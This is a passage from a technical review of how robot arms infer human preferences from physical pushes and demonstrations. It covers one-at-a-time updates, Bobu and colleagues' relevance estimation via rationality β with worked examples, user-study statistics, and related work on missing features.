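The result for the table weight is direct evidence that caution has a downside. It is also surprising, because the rule did badly when only one weight was wrong, which is where the assumption that people mean to change one feature should fit best.

A likely reason is that the robot sometimes picked the wrong feature. Suppose a downward push lasts ten timesteps, and during three of them the cup's tilt changes more than its height. The naive robot learns about the table at all ten timesteps, while the one-at-a-time robot learns about it at only seven. A person could make up the difference by pushing for longer, but participants did not spend significantly more time pushing.

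Losey and colleagues suggest that one-at-a-time learning becomes more useful as the teaching task gets more complex, with more parts of the objective needing to change. But the number of wrong weights cannot be the whole explanation, because the rule still helped in their simulation, where only one weight was wrong. The conflict may arise partly from different measures, since the simulation's main result is how long the person had to correct the robot, while the drawback in the user study was a less accurate final height.

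A more specific account fits both tasks. When only the table weight is wrong, most pushes are about the table, and the naive robot uses all of them. When the cup weight is wrong too, people also push to turn the cup, and the side effects of those pushes disturb the naive robot's table weight. This would explain why caution made the table weight worse in the easier task and better in the harder one. It also agrees with Losey and colleagues' observation that the naive robot's match with the true weights dipped partway through the harder task. They attribute the dip to participants accidentally teaching the wrong thing and having to undo it.

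The study can't settle the matter because it had only one task of each kind. The harder task had a second wrong weight, but that weight was for orientation, which may be harder to correct by hand. A task in which only the orientation weight was wrong would help separate these two explanations. Participants also knew which rule the robot was using. In the abstract reprinted by CHAI, the researchers describe the method as letting the human and robot together focus on one feature at a time, and some of the advantage may have come from people organising their teaching that way.

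*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) later tested tasks with more features. Twelve people taught a robot arm to carry a cup past a pitcher and a plate, with three features in one task and four in the other two. With one-at-a-time learning, as with another cautious method, some participants spent a long time correcting the robot and still ended with high regret, while others gave up after a few corrections. The team's own method, also called StROL, gave significantly lower regret and correction time. It adds a term to the update, and designers train that term in advance on simulated people who make errors. The preferences taught in two of the three tasks were among those used in that training.

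The participants did not try the naive update, so the study cannot show whether the advantage of one-at-a-time learning over it grows with the number of features. The study does show that having more features is not enough to make one-at-a-time learning work well. Mehta and colleagues judge that the rule helps filter out poor input but slows learning overall.

### Side effects that nobody can avoid

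The task makes some side effects unavoidable, but the one-at-a-time rule treats them as clumsiness. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) studied two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong place. A person can push only one arm at a time, so moving the bag towards the right place also squeezes or stretches it, and she then corrects this by pushing the other arm. A robot that interprets the first push without considering the second may conclude that she doesn't mind the bag being squashed.

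Li and colleagues' method evaluates the pushes together. For each candidate set of weights, it adds up the reward of the path after each push, counting recent ones more heavily, and subtracts the effort. It then compares this total with the highest total that the same number of pushes could have achieved under those weights. A set of weights is plausible if her total is close to the highest.

Nine people corrected the two arms, and the robot had to choose among three possible rewards. It chose correctly 82 percent of the time when it judged the whole sequence, 53 percent when it compared only the first and last paths, and 31 percent, no better than guessing, when it treated each push separately. That last method used all the features, so its result doesn't measure how well learning about one feature at a time would work. A robot learning that way would ignore the squeeze whenever it was smaller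 than the intended change. If the squeeze was larger, the robot would learn only about the squeeze and couldn't tell that the next push was a repair.

Wang looks at what happened before the person intervened. One of her models assumes that participants thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse until they stepped in. This model predicted corrections well. Comparing the corrected path with the plan it replaced worked particularly well for inferring the person's goal. A robot might use the same information to find which feature was getting worse before a push, although Wang tested goals rather than individual features.

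Sometimes a push fits two explanations equally well. Ngui and colleagues placed a cup beside a laptop and generated robot movements meant to teach their models to avoid only the laptop. None of the models learned that the laptop was what mattered, because every movement away from it was also away from the cup. Choosing the feature that changed more would not help, since the distances to the two objects change almost together.

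Their solution is to let the person move the laptop while the robot repeats the same motion. Because the motion stays the same, the edit can only be about the object that moved. With these edits, a model that represented each object's position relative to the gripper learned nearly the right feature. Two models based on graphs of the scene learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method still failed to connect the feature with the laptop. The researchers generated all the examples themselves, so we don't yet know whether people would find such edits natural.

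### Letting people say which feature they mean

People can also say what they are correcting. Abi Nader and colleagues cite the one-at-a-time work for the idea that people correct specific aspects of behaviour, but use a language model to identify those aspects from speech. The model selects the cone feature when someone says "Stay away from the cones", and may select several features for a vaguer remark. The learning rate then stays close to its normal value for the selected features and drops almost to zero for the rest. This avoids assuming that the person meant exactly one feature, or that the feature they meant is the one that changed most.

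They tested the idea on a simulated car that had to avoid a cone with a puddle nearby. After four corrections, the error in the learned weights was 0.594 with the naive update and 0.303 when they used language to select the features. The full method, in which a language model also estimates how far each weight should move and with what confidence, reduced the error to 0.076. For a simulated arm that had to go around a block, selecting features barely helped. The error was 0.1018 with the naive update, 0.1000 with selection and 0.0444 with the full method. The size of the change can therefore lead to wrong weights even when the right features are selected.

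In a study with 15 non-experts at a steering wheel, the full method had a lower error than the naive update (p = 0.040), and participants found it easier to understand (p = 0.023) but not significantly easier to use. One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it by mistake. The full method weighed her words against her steering and avoided the wrong update. Choosing the right feature would not have been enough, because she was steering in the wrong direction.

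## Judging whether a correction is relevant

The one-at-a-time rule always changes one weight, even when a person pushes the robot to correct something it has no feature for. Bobu and colleagues' 2018 method lets the robot learn little or nothing from a push. For each push, the robot estimates whether the person was correcting something it can represent. The push is relevant (r = 1) if she was and irrelevant (r = 0) otherwise.

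The effort a person puts into a correction is evidence of whether it is relevant. Someone who wants the cup lower will usually push it roughly straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup sinks a little, she probably wanted something else, because she could have lowered it just as far with much less effort.

### Finding the easiest push with the same effect

The method starts from a noisily rational person who also dislikes effort:

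P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(β(θ·Φ(ξ_person) − λ‖u‖²))

Here u is her push, recorded as a torque at each of the arm's seven joints. The effort ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared torques, and λ sets how much she minds it. (The paper uses costs, which a person wants to be low. In this account higher reward is better, so the weights have the opposite sign.)

Ideally the robot would keep a joint belief over β and θ, as a later version does for demonstrations, but with continuous weights this takes too long to compute while the arm is moving. Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot first estimate how efficient the push was, then update its weights.

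To make the split possible, they assume that the person first decides which features the path should have and then chooses a push that will produce them. All pushes that produce the same features earn the same reward, whatever θ is, so only their effort distinguishes them. The robot looks for the easiest one, u*:

minimise ‖u‖² subject to Φ(ξ_robot + μA⁻¹U) = Φ(ξ_person)

U holds the push, as in the naive update. The difference ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² is the person's excess effort.

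We can split a push into a part that lowers the cup and a part that doesn't affect its height. The easiest push has only the first part, so the excess effort is the square of the second part. In an invented example, two pushes each have a lowering part of 2. The other part is 0.71 in the first push, so the total effort is 4 + 0.5 and the excess is 0.5. In the second push it is 2.83, so the total is 4 + 8 and the excess is 8. Both pushes lower the cup equally, so ΔΦ is the same and the naive rule would give the same update for both.

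### Turning wasted effort into an estimate of β

To find the probability of the observed push, the robot has to compare it with every other push that she could have made. Bobu and colleagues approximate that comparison with a bell curve around u*. The logarithm of the probability is then

−β(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + a constant

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is 7 for this arm. The first term favours a low β if she wasted effort, and the second favours a high β. They balance at

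β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

In this approximation, a person with rationality β wastes k/(2β) of effort on average, so β̂ is the value of β for which the observed waste would be average. This gives β̂ = 7 / (2 × 0.5) = 7 for the first push above and β̂ = 7 / (2 × 8) ≈ 0.44 for the second.

The search for u* allows any combination of seven joint torques, including some that no single hand could produce. Even a skilled push will therefore usually look somewhat wasteful. This is one reason β̂ means little by itself and the robot needs recordings of real pushes to interpret it.

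### From β̂ to a probability of relevance

Bobu and colleagues recorded people correcting known features and labelled each push as relevant or irrelevant. They then fitted a curve to the values of β̂ in each group, using the chi-squared family, a set of curves over positive numbers. Bayes' rule combines the two curves:

P(r=1 | β̂) = P(β̂ | r=1)P(r=1) / [P(β̂ | r=1)P(r=1) + P(β̂ | r=0)P(r=0)]

Before the push, the robot considers relevance and irrelevance equally likely.

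Suppose β̂ follows a chi-squared curve with a mean of 6 for relevant pushes and 1 for irrelevant ones. At β̂ = 7, the relevant curve is about 20 times as high as the irrelevant one, so the probability of relevance is 95 percent. At β̂ = 0.44, the irrelevant curve is about 50 times as high, so the probability of relevance is 2 percent.

The designer also chooses the starting odds. If the designer expected nine out of ten pushes to be relevant, instead of half, the second figure would rise from 2 to 15 percent.

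People often change several features by accident, so the robot makes a separate estimate for each feature, using separate curves. For example, someone who straightens a cup may also lift it slightly. If her push is an efficient way to turn the cup but an inefficient way to lift it, the robot learns about orientation but hardly anything about height. Unlike the one-at-a-time rule, this method doesn't fix the number of features that one push can change.

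### The weighted update

The robot now has two explanations for the features of the path she pushed it onto. If the push is relevant, paths with more reward are more likely, and the probability is roughly proportional to exp(θ·ΔΦ), as in the naive update. If it is irrelevant, the features do not depend on θ at all, and the robot treats ΔΦ as random noise around zero:

G = c exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

where ν sets how narrow the noise is and c makes the probabilities sum to one. Write p for P(r=1 | β̂). The robot adds the two explanations together, weighted by p and 1 − p, and multiplies by a bell-curve prior like the one behind the naive update, centred on its current weights. The most probable new weights are

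θ̂′ = θ̂ + αwΔΦ

w = p exp(θ̂′·ΔΦ) / [p exp(θ̂′·ΔΦ) + (1 − p)G]

If p = 1, the second term in the denominator disappears, so w = 1 and the formula becomes the naive rule. If p = 0, then w = 0 and the estimate does not change. Between these extremes, w depends on both p and how well each explanation fits the feature change. The new weights θ̂′ appear on both sides of the equation, so the robot solves for them numerically.

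The next table shows the update each push produces. It assumes a single weight that starts at 0, with ΔΦ = 0.4, α = 0.5, ν = 3 and the chi-squared curves above. The middle row shows a third push with the same effect on the cup.

| Excess effort | β̂ | Probability of relevance | w | New weight, naive | New weight, relevance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.195 |
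| 1.75 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.121 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.006 |

The method therefore discounts pushes to varying degrees, with no fixed cut-off at which it starts to ignore them. A designer who wants a cut-off would have to choose it separately.

A badly chosen ν can undo this. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues show that G approaches zero when ν is very small or very large, and the robot then learns fully from everything. With ν = 100 in the example, the robot would be 98 percent sure that the wasteful push was irrelevant, yet it would still make almost the whole naive update. A change of 0.4 is so improbable under such narrow noise that a relevant push, though unlikely, is a better explanation for it.

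They recommend using recorded pushes to choose ν so that irrelevant pushes barely change the weights and relevant ones change them properly, but they had no automatic way to choose it. The effort setting λ needs less care because it rescales every β̂ by the same factor, which makes no difference as long as the designer uses the same λ when fitting the curves.

After each update the robot plans a new path, and it ignores further torque readings until it finishes planning. This takes longer than the sixtieth of a second the designers wanted. The published software, *beta adaptive pHRI*, lets a designer switch between this method, the naive rule and the one-at-a-time rule.

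### Testing the estimate on recorded pushes

Before letting the robot learn this way, Bobu and colleagues checked whether β̂ separates the two kinds of push. Twelve people each corrected a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. The researchers told them to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its orientation, and to step in only once per run. The robot recorded their pushes but did not learn from them.

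The researchers then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known different subsets of the features. A push to straighten the cup counts as relevant if the robot has a feature for orientation, and as irrelevant if it has only a feature for the table. The same recorded push could therefore appear in both the relevant and the irrelevant group, so the comparison did not depend on the pushes in one group being more skilful than those in the other.

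Relevant pushes had significantly higher β̂ (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Values for irrelevant pushes clustered near zero. Values for relevant pushes varied widely because some people correct a robot more efficiently than others. Irrelevant pushes also noticeably changed the known features, so a naive robot would have learned from them.

The 521 in the F statistic reflects the number of measurements, which came from twelve people. More importantly, the F test compares averages, so it doesn't show how often the robot would misjudge a single push. With the curves assumed above, 9 percent of relevant pushes would look more likely to be irrelevant, and 15 percent of irrelevant pushes would look more likely to be relevant. The real error rates depend on how much the fitted curves overlap.

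### Twelve people and a robot with a missing feature

The online study compared the relevance method with the naive rule while the robot was learning. In two of its four tasks, the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, one task gave the robot the feature that people needed to correct, and the other left it out.

Twelve people aged 18 to 30 took part, ten with technical backgrounds. Each did every task with both methods, in random order, without knowing how the methods worked. They had one practice round and two recorded rounds each time. In the tasks with a missing feature, the researchers also told them to correct any other unwanted changes in the robot's path.

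In an example from the 2020 paper, the robot had a feature only for distance from the table. When someone pushed the cup down, both methods learned the correct weight. When someone instead tried to keep the cup upright, the naive robot learned a series of wrong table weights, and its path swung up and down. With the relevance method, β̂ was low from the start and the path stayed smooth, although the robot still did not learn to keep the cup upright.

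The table compares the relevance method with the naive rule. The path-length results come from the 2020 paper.

| Measure | Irrelevant corrections | Relevant corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | lower (p = 0.001) | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Path through weight space | shorter (p = 0.0025) | no significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

The effect of the method depended significantly on whether the corrections were relevant, both for regret (F(1,187) = 6.77) and for path length (F(1,187) = 33.3), as the researchers had predicted.

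Participants also reported less unintended learning with the relevance method (F = 9.15, p = 0.0046), on a scale that included having to undo their own corrections. The printed degrees of freedom, 1 and 7, would give a p-value of about 0.019, so there is probably a misprint, but the result is significant either way. Participants did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. The paper combines all the tasks into one result per scale, so we can't tell from the survey whether people felt the benefit only when the feature was missing, as the researchers had predicted.

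The results for irrelevant corrections are good evidence that the method prevents harm, but even a robot that never learns might have done well on them, since it is usually best to learn nothing from a push when the feature is missing. The method is valuable because the same robot also learned from relevant corrections. The study did not include the one-at-a-time rule, so we don't know how much of the benefit a simpler form of caution would have provided.

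### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Bobu and colleagues predicted that their method would not be inferior to the naive rule when corrections were relevant, and they took the p-value of 0.9991 as support. A p-value this high is reassuring because it means the observed difference in regret was very small compared with the variation in the data, but it does not show how large a true difference the study could have missed.

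*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. An equivalence test separates these two cases. The researcher first decides what size of difference would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the usual 5 percent level, this means checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the chosen limits.

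For the cup robot, the designer might set the limit at one centimetre, accepting that the robot may carry the cup that much further from its ideal height in order to prevent unintended learning. If the 90 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 0.6 centimetres, the cautious method would be within the limit. If it ran from −2 to 2, an ordinary test would still find no significant difference, but the method might be carrying the cup two centimetres further from its ideal height, twice what the designer had accepted.

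Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives a formula for how many people such a test needs. When everyone tries both methods and the true difference is zero, an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence requires about

n = 8.56 / Δ²

people, where Δ is the limit measured in standard deviations of the difference between each person's two results. With 12 people, Δ is about 0.84, which is around what psychologists conventionally call a large effect. A limit of 0.5 needs 35 people, and a limit of 0.3 needs 96.

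*Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) describes 29 participants as typical for laboratory studies of human-robot collaboration. With that many participants, Δ would fall only to 0.54 in a design like this.

The researchers' prediction was one-sided, since it would not be a problem if the cautious robot learned better. Lakens describes a test for this case, which only has to rule out that the cautious robot learns worse by more than the limit. This test needs fewer people, about 25 for a limit of 0.5, but with 12 it could only rule out differences larger than about 0.72.

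The study also did not report how hard or how long people pushed, which is where the downside of caution would likely appear. If the robot discounts a sincere push, the person can push again. The final path may then be just as good, and regret almost unchanged, even though she did more work.

### A clumsy but sincere push

Suppose the woman does want the cup lower but can only reach the arm from the side. Her excess effort is 8, and the robot changes its weight by 0.006 instead of the 0.2 under the naive rule. She would need roughly thirty such pushes to teach it what one push teaches the naive robot. Her errors are consistent, so pushing more often does not make any single push look more relevant.

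The strength of a push matters as well as its direction, because β̂ depends on the amount of excess effort rather than its share of the total. If someone makes the efficient push from the worked example twice as hard in the same direction, the excess effort rises from 0.5 to 2. β̂ then falls from 7 to 1.75, and the probability of relevance falls from 95 to 39 percent. So if a person pushes harder because the robot did not respond, the robot may discount her correction more heavily.

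The robot can also mistake a gentle, irrelevant push for a relevant one. If the mostly sideways push is a quarter as strong, its excess is only 0.5, and the robot treats it as relevant. Each such push does little harm because the feature change is also a quarter as large, but a series of them can teach the robot something that one strong push would not.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that people trade effort against precision, which is related to the assumption that effort reveals intention. Sixty people supervised an arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and corrected it whenever they saw fit. The arm's plan would succeed in 75 percent of trials when the arm was competent and in 25 percent when it was incompetent. Its motion also varied in how obvious it made the goal.

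People who put more effort into a correction tended to place the shape more precisely, but the correlation was weak in every condition. For the incompetent robot, the correlation was significantly weaker when the arm exaggerated its motion to reveal its goal than when it took the efficient route (p = 0.0075).

The result suggests that effort varies for many reasons besides what a person is trying to achieve, though the study did not directly test β̂, which compares the effort of a push with the least effort that would have the same effect. Wang and colleagues recommend relying less on effort as a guide when an incompetent robot moves in the exaggerated way. This is a difficulty for the relevance method, because a robot with the wrong objective is the one that needs correcting.

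### An efficient push with another motive

The woman in the opening example might move the arm away from herself by pressing it straight down. Her push is then an efficient way to lower the cup, so β̂ is high. The robot changes its table weight by 0.195, almost as much as it would under the naive rule, although she does not care about the table. The method compares her push with other ways of achieving the same effect, which gives no information about why she wanted that effect.

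Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, calls this kind of error the method's greatest drawback. The risk grows as a designer adds features. With the curves assumed earlier, an irrelevant push has a 15 percent chance of looking relevant to any one feature. If the chances were independent, it would look relevant to at least one of three features 38 percent of the time and to at least one of ten features 80 percent. Real features are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

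An accidental knock may also press the arm straight down, as when someone bumps it while reaching for a plate. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) describes a robot that uses one neural network to detect that a person has touched the arm and a second to classify the contact as intentional or accidental. The arm then yields to an intentional push and moves away from an accidental one. Running such a check before estimating β̂ would filter out the knock, but not the woman's deliberate push.

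People also make deliberate, efficient corrections that the robot does not need. In Wang and colleagues' study, participants corrected the competent robot in 9.8 percent of the trials in which it would have succeeded anyway, compared with 2.0 percent for the incompetent one. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble. They consider unneeded corrections less harmful than missed ones, because an unneeded correction still guides the robot towards the right goal. That holds when the task is to reach a known target, but when a robot learns weights, an unneeded push can move a correct weight too far.

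### Calibration data from other people

The curves for β̂ come from people who may never use the robot again. In the online study, the method still distinguished relevant tasks from irrelevant ones reasonably well, although the participants had never used the robot before and so cannot have supplied the calibration data.

This was a fairly easy test of transfer, however, because the online participants were young adults from the campus community using the same kind of arm on a similar task. They also corrected the cup's height and orientation, as people in the offline test had. In homes, some users will push differently, and some will correct the robot for reasons that the calibration didn't include. If one user's relevant pushes had an average β̂ of 2 instead of 6, then under the assumed curves the robot would classify 65 percent of them as more likely irrelevant than relevant, compared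 with 9 percent for the people it was calibrated on.

A robot could refit the curves for each user, but it would need pushes labeled with their purpose. Bobu and colleagues had these labels because they told people what to correct. Without them, a low β̂ might mean that the robot lacks a feature or that its model of how this person pushes is wrong, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper that the method can't tell which.

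Speech offers evidence of relevance that does not depend on how someone pushes the robot. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person corrects the robot with a remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model takes the remark and the list of current features and outputs whether those features are enough to capture what the person said. This is close to deciding whether r is 1 or 0. The remark could help when someone pushes clumsily, and could also reveal the motive behind an efficient push. But the language model outputs only yes or no, so the robot cannot scale its learning to the probability that a remark is about features it knows.

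## Estimating trust and preferences together from demonstrations

A demonstration shows the robot a whole path, and the robot can analyse it after the person has finished. It therefore doesn't need the shortcut that makes the relevance method fast enough for pushes, which is to estimate β first and update the weights afterwards. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues estimate both at once. Their robot keeps a joint belief, meaning a probability for every combination of reward weights θ and rationality coefficient β. After each demonstration ξ it applies Bayes' rule:

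b′(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ′))

The sum runs over the paths ξ′ that the person could have shown. This is the usual noisily rational model, except that β is also unknown.

If a demonstration scores well under some θ, the combination of that θ with a high β gains the most probability. If it scores badly under every θ, high values of β lose almost all their probability to low ones. A low β for every θ therefore indicates that none of the robot's hypotheses fits. Unlike the relevance method, this method doesn't need recordings labelled with what people were trying to do.

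### Four combinations worked by hand

Suppose the robot knows two features, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. It considers only two sets of weights, θ = (1, 0) for someone who cares about the table and θ = (0, 1) for someone who cares about the laptop. It also considers two values of β, 3 and 0.1, and starts with a probability of 25 percent for each of the four combinations. The person can show one of three paths (all the numbers are invented):

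| Path | Closeness to the table | Distance from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | 1 | 0 |
| Around the laptop | 0 | 1 |
| Away from her body | 0.3 | 0 |

The robot has no feature for distance from her body. The third path just happens to run slightly nearer the table than the second.

For someone who cares about the table, with β = 3, the three paths get weights exp(3) = 20.1, exp(0) = 1 and exp(0.9) = 2.5. These add up to about 23.5, so the probability of the low path is 20.1 / 23.5 = 0.85. The other entries follow the same way.

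| She cares about | β | Probability of the low path | Belief after seeing it | Probability of the path away from her body | Belief after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the table | 3 | 0.85 | 54% | 0.10 | 13% |
| the table | 0.1 | 0.35 | 22% | 0.33 | 41% |
| the laptop | 3 | 0.05 | 3% | 0.05 | 6% |
| the laptop | 0.1 | 0.32 | 20% | 0.32 | 40% |

After the low path, the most probable combination is that she cares about the table and β is high, at 54 percent. Two more demonstrations of the same path raise this to 89 percent. After the path away from her body, the two combinations with low β have a total probability of 81 percent, split almost evenly between them. The probability that she cares about the table is then 54 percent, hardly more than at the start.

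A robot with β fixed at 3 would compare only two of these rows. It would be 70 percent sure that she cares about the table after seeing one path away from her body, and 98 percent sure after five. A robot that estimates β and her preferences together would be only 53 percent sure after the same five demonstrations. It could still become overconfident, since the third path fits a preference about the table slightly better even when β is 0.1, but it would need about 110 identical demonstrations to reach 90 percent.

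*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) found the same contrast on a simulated arm. A person steers the arm by keyboard while the robot infers the goal and helps. The researchers made the arm follow an efficient path to a goal that the robot did not know. The robot's belief in one of its two known goals quickly rose to 1, so a robot that helped in proportion to its belief would have taken all control from the person. The estimate of β stayed low for both known goals, so a robot that used it would have left the person in full control.

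### Why θ needs a fixed length

The comparison works only because both sets of weights in the example have length one. If the robot allowed weights of any length, θ = (30, 0) with β = 0.1 would predict the same behaviour as θ = (1, 0) with β = 3. The robot could then explain a perfect demonstration with a low β and long weights, so a low β would no longer be a warning.

Even with a fixed length, β depends on the units of the features. If the designer measured closeness to the table in centimetres instead of metres, the feature totals would be a hundred times larger, and the β estimated from the same demonstration would be a hundred times smaller. No single value of β is therefore low in general. Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated paths to help choose the threshold. The robot then treats its hypothesis space as misspecified if, for every θ, the most probable β is below that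 threshold.

### The full computation

The real robot had three features: efficiency of movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. Each feature's weight could be 0, 0.5 or 1 before the researchers scaled the vectors to length one. That gives 27 combinations, but one is all zeros and seven others point in the same direction as another vector, which leaves 19. For β they used nine values: 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The robot therefore kept a probability for each of the 171 pairs of weight vector and β, all equal at the start. Because no weight could be negative, it could not represent a person who wanted the cup high above the table.

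Summing over every path an arm might take is impossible, so the researchers used a sample of 1,500. They generated each path by drawing random weights and computing the best path for them. They acknowledge that this sampling method has no theoretical justification, though it worked well in practice.

The choice of sampled paths affects which demonstrations look deliberate. For a given θ, the slope of log P(ξ | θ, β) at β = 0 is the demonstration's reward minus the average reward of the sampled paths. A single demonstration therefore favours a β above zero only if its reward under θ is higher than that average. In the worked example, the path away from her body has a closeness of 0.3, and the average of the three paths is 0.43, so it does not look like an attempt to keep the cup low. Adding two paths with a closeness of 0 to the set would lower the average to 0.26, and the same demonstration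 would then be weak evidence that she cares about the table.

The grid is practical only for a few features. With three levels for each weight, *d* features give 3ᵈ − 2ᵈ different directions, or 19 for three features and 58,025 for ten. Bobu and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with random sampling for larger problems. Newer methods can handle much larger problems, but without the joint belief. For example, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a distribution over rewards from the raw pixels of Atari games, but they take β as a given constant.

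### Twelve demonstrations in each of four cases

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee across a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. Each person first practised moving the arm. The researchers then computed the robot's belief after single demonstrations and after all 12 together.

| What people tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | Single demonstrations | All 12 together |
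|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | yes | high β on the right weights in 10 of 12 | right weights, lower β |
| Keep the cup away from their body | no | low β for all weights | still more probability on the lowest β |
| The same, from a different position | no | high β on the laptop for some, low β for all weights for others | low β, with the laptop slightly ahead |
| Keep the cup close to the table | yes, but it was hard to show | several sets of weights plausible | right weights, fairly high β |

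In the first case, β peaked at about 100 for one good demonstration but at only about 1 for the whole set. Two people had let the cup come too close to the laptop, which would be extremely improbable at β = 100, and the robot had to fit one β to all the demonstrations. The probability of the right weights still rose, so the robot became more certain of what people wanted while trusting each demonstration less. This is reasonable when some demonstrations are careless.

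In the second case, the method worked as intended. A flawless, computer-generated path that avoided the person's body also produced a low β, so clumsiness was not the cause. With twelve demonstrations, the low β was a stronger warning.

In the third case, the robot drew a confident but wrong conclusion from some of the demonstrations. People again tried to protect their clothes from the coffee, but they now stood where some of the paths that avoided their body also stayed well away from the laptop. When a person chose one of these paths, the robot inferred with a high β that they cared only about the laptop. Other people took the shortest route around themselves and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β for all weights. The pooled belief was cautious only because it included this second group. If everyone had stayed well away from the laptop, nothing in the data would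 have contradicted the robot's wrong inference.

This failure may do no harm while the laptop stays near the person, since a robot that avoids the laptop also avoids the person. But if someone moves the laptop away, the robot will keep avoiding the laptop and stop protecting the person.

The fourth case had a different cause. The table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point of the path, so the best possible path drops to the table at once and then runs just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and more natural. After one demonstration, several sets of weights therefore remained plausible, though the robot tended to favour those with a large weight on the table. With all 12 demonstrations, it identified the right weights. The errors cannot have averaged out, because everyone made much the same one. More probably, even a gradual descent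 kept the cup closer to the table than most of the sampled paths did, and this small advantage added up over the 12 demonstrations.

These case studies do not provide error rates. Each used one arrangement of the room, and the researchers judged the beliefs by inspection rather than against a threshold chosen beforehand. The robot also never carried out the task with what it had learned. The demonstrations therefore show that β can reveal a missing feature, but the evidence that using β improves a robot's behaviour comes from the study of pushes.

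### A rich hypothesis space can fit any single demonstration

The risk of an error like the one in the third case grows with the number of features, as it does for pushes. Adding features makes it less likely that the right one is missing, but harder to notice when it is.

Bobu and colleagues' answer is to collect more, and more varied, input. Each demonstration may fit some wrong hypothesis, but eventually no single hypothesis will fit all of them. Suppose each wrong hypothesis has a 20 percent chance of fitting an unrelated demonstration well, and these chances are independent. With 19 hypotheses, the chance that at least one fits a single demonstration is 99 percent, but the chance that the same one fits five in a row is only 0.6 percent. With 1,000 hypotheses, the chance that the same one fits five in a row is 27 percent, but for ten in a row it is 0.01 percent. The number of demonstrations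 needed therefore grows much more slowly than the number of hypotheses.

That calculation assumes the demonstrations are independent, and repetition alone does not make them so. If the laptop is always placed where a path that avoids the person also avoids the laptop, the laptop hypothesis has a close to 100 percent chance of fitting each demonstration. Moving the laptop once would test the hypothesis better than another dozen demonstrations with it in the same place. Bobu leaves open how much data is enough, and a high β does not show whether the robot's demonstrations have been varied enough.

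Collecting more demonstrations is also hard work for people. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* gives this as a reason for using speech to find out which features matter and demonstrations only to learn their weights.

### A missing feature or a wrong model of the person

As with pushes, a low β can mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that people don't choose paths the way the Boltzmann model assumes. A designer would have to add a feature in the first case and change the observation model in the second.

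*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical version of the problem. Doctors always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up 25 percent of patients, and treatment B to the rest, but the records leave out blood pressure. A standard learner concludes that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. The Boltzmann model fits these records exactly if β times the difference in reward is 1.1, since it then predicts B in 75 percent of cases. But the doctors made no mistakes. Benac and colleagues note that which explanation to prefer depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more.

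Their method assumes that the doctors' treatments were close to optimal. It first learns one reward function for all patients from the recorded data, then keeps that function fixed and finds the smallest adjustment to each patient's rewards that would make the treatments look close to optimal. The size of the adjustment indicates how much information may be missing. In simulated navigation tasks, the adjustment was 1.2 and 1.1 when the learner lacked one yes-or-no fact about each trip, and 2.7 when it lacked two. In real intensive-care data, the adjustment was 13.66 when the learner had only the time. It hardly changed when the researchers added measurements with little relevance to treatment (13.56), but fell to 5.63 when they added all the recorded measurements.

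The method can also show where the missing information matters. In the navigation tasks, the adjustments were concentrated where people in the same recorded position went different ways. A robot could use something similar to find the part of a path its features don't explain. But the method does not test whether the experts were close to optimal. The remaining 5.63 in the intensive-care data could reflect things the doctors saw at the bedside, mistakes they made, or both.

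Better data cannot fully remove this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always pick a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. Seeing the person in more situations does not necessarily help, because such a planner can fit those too.

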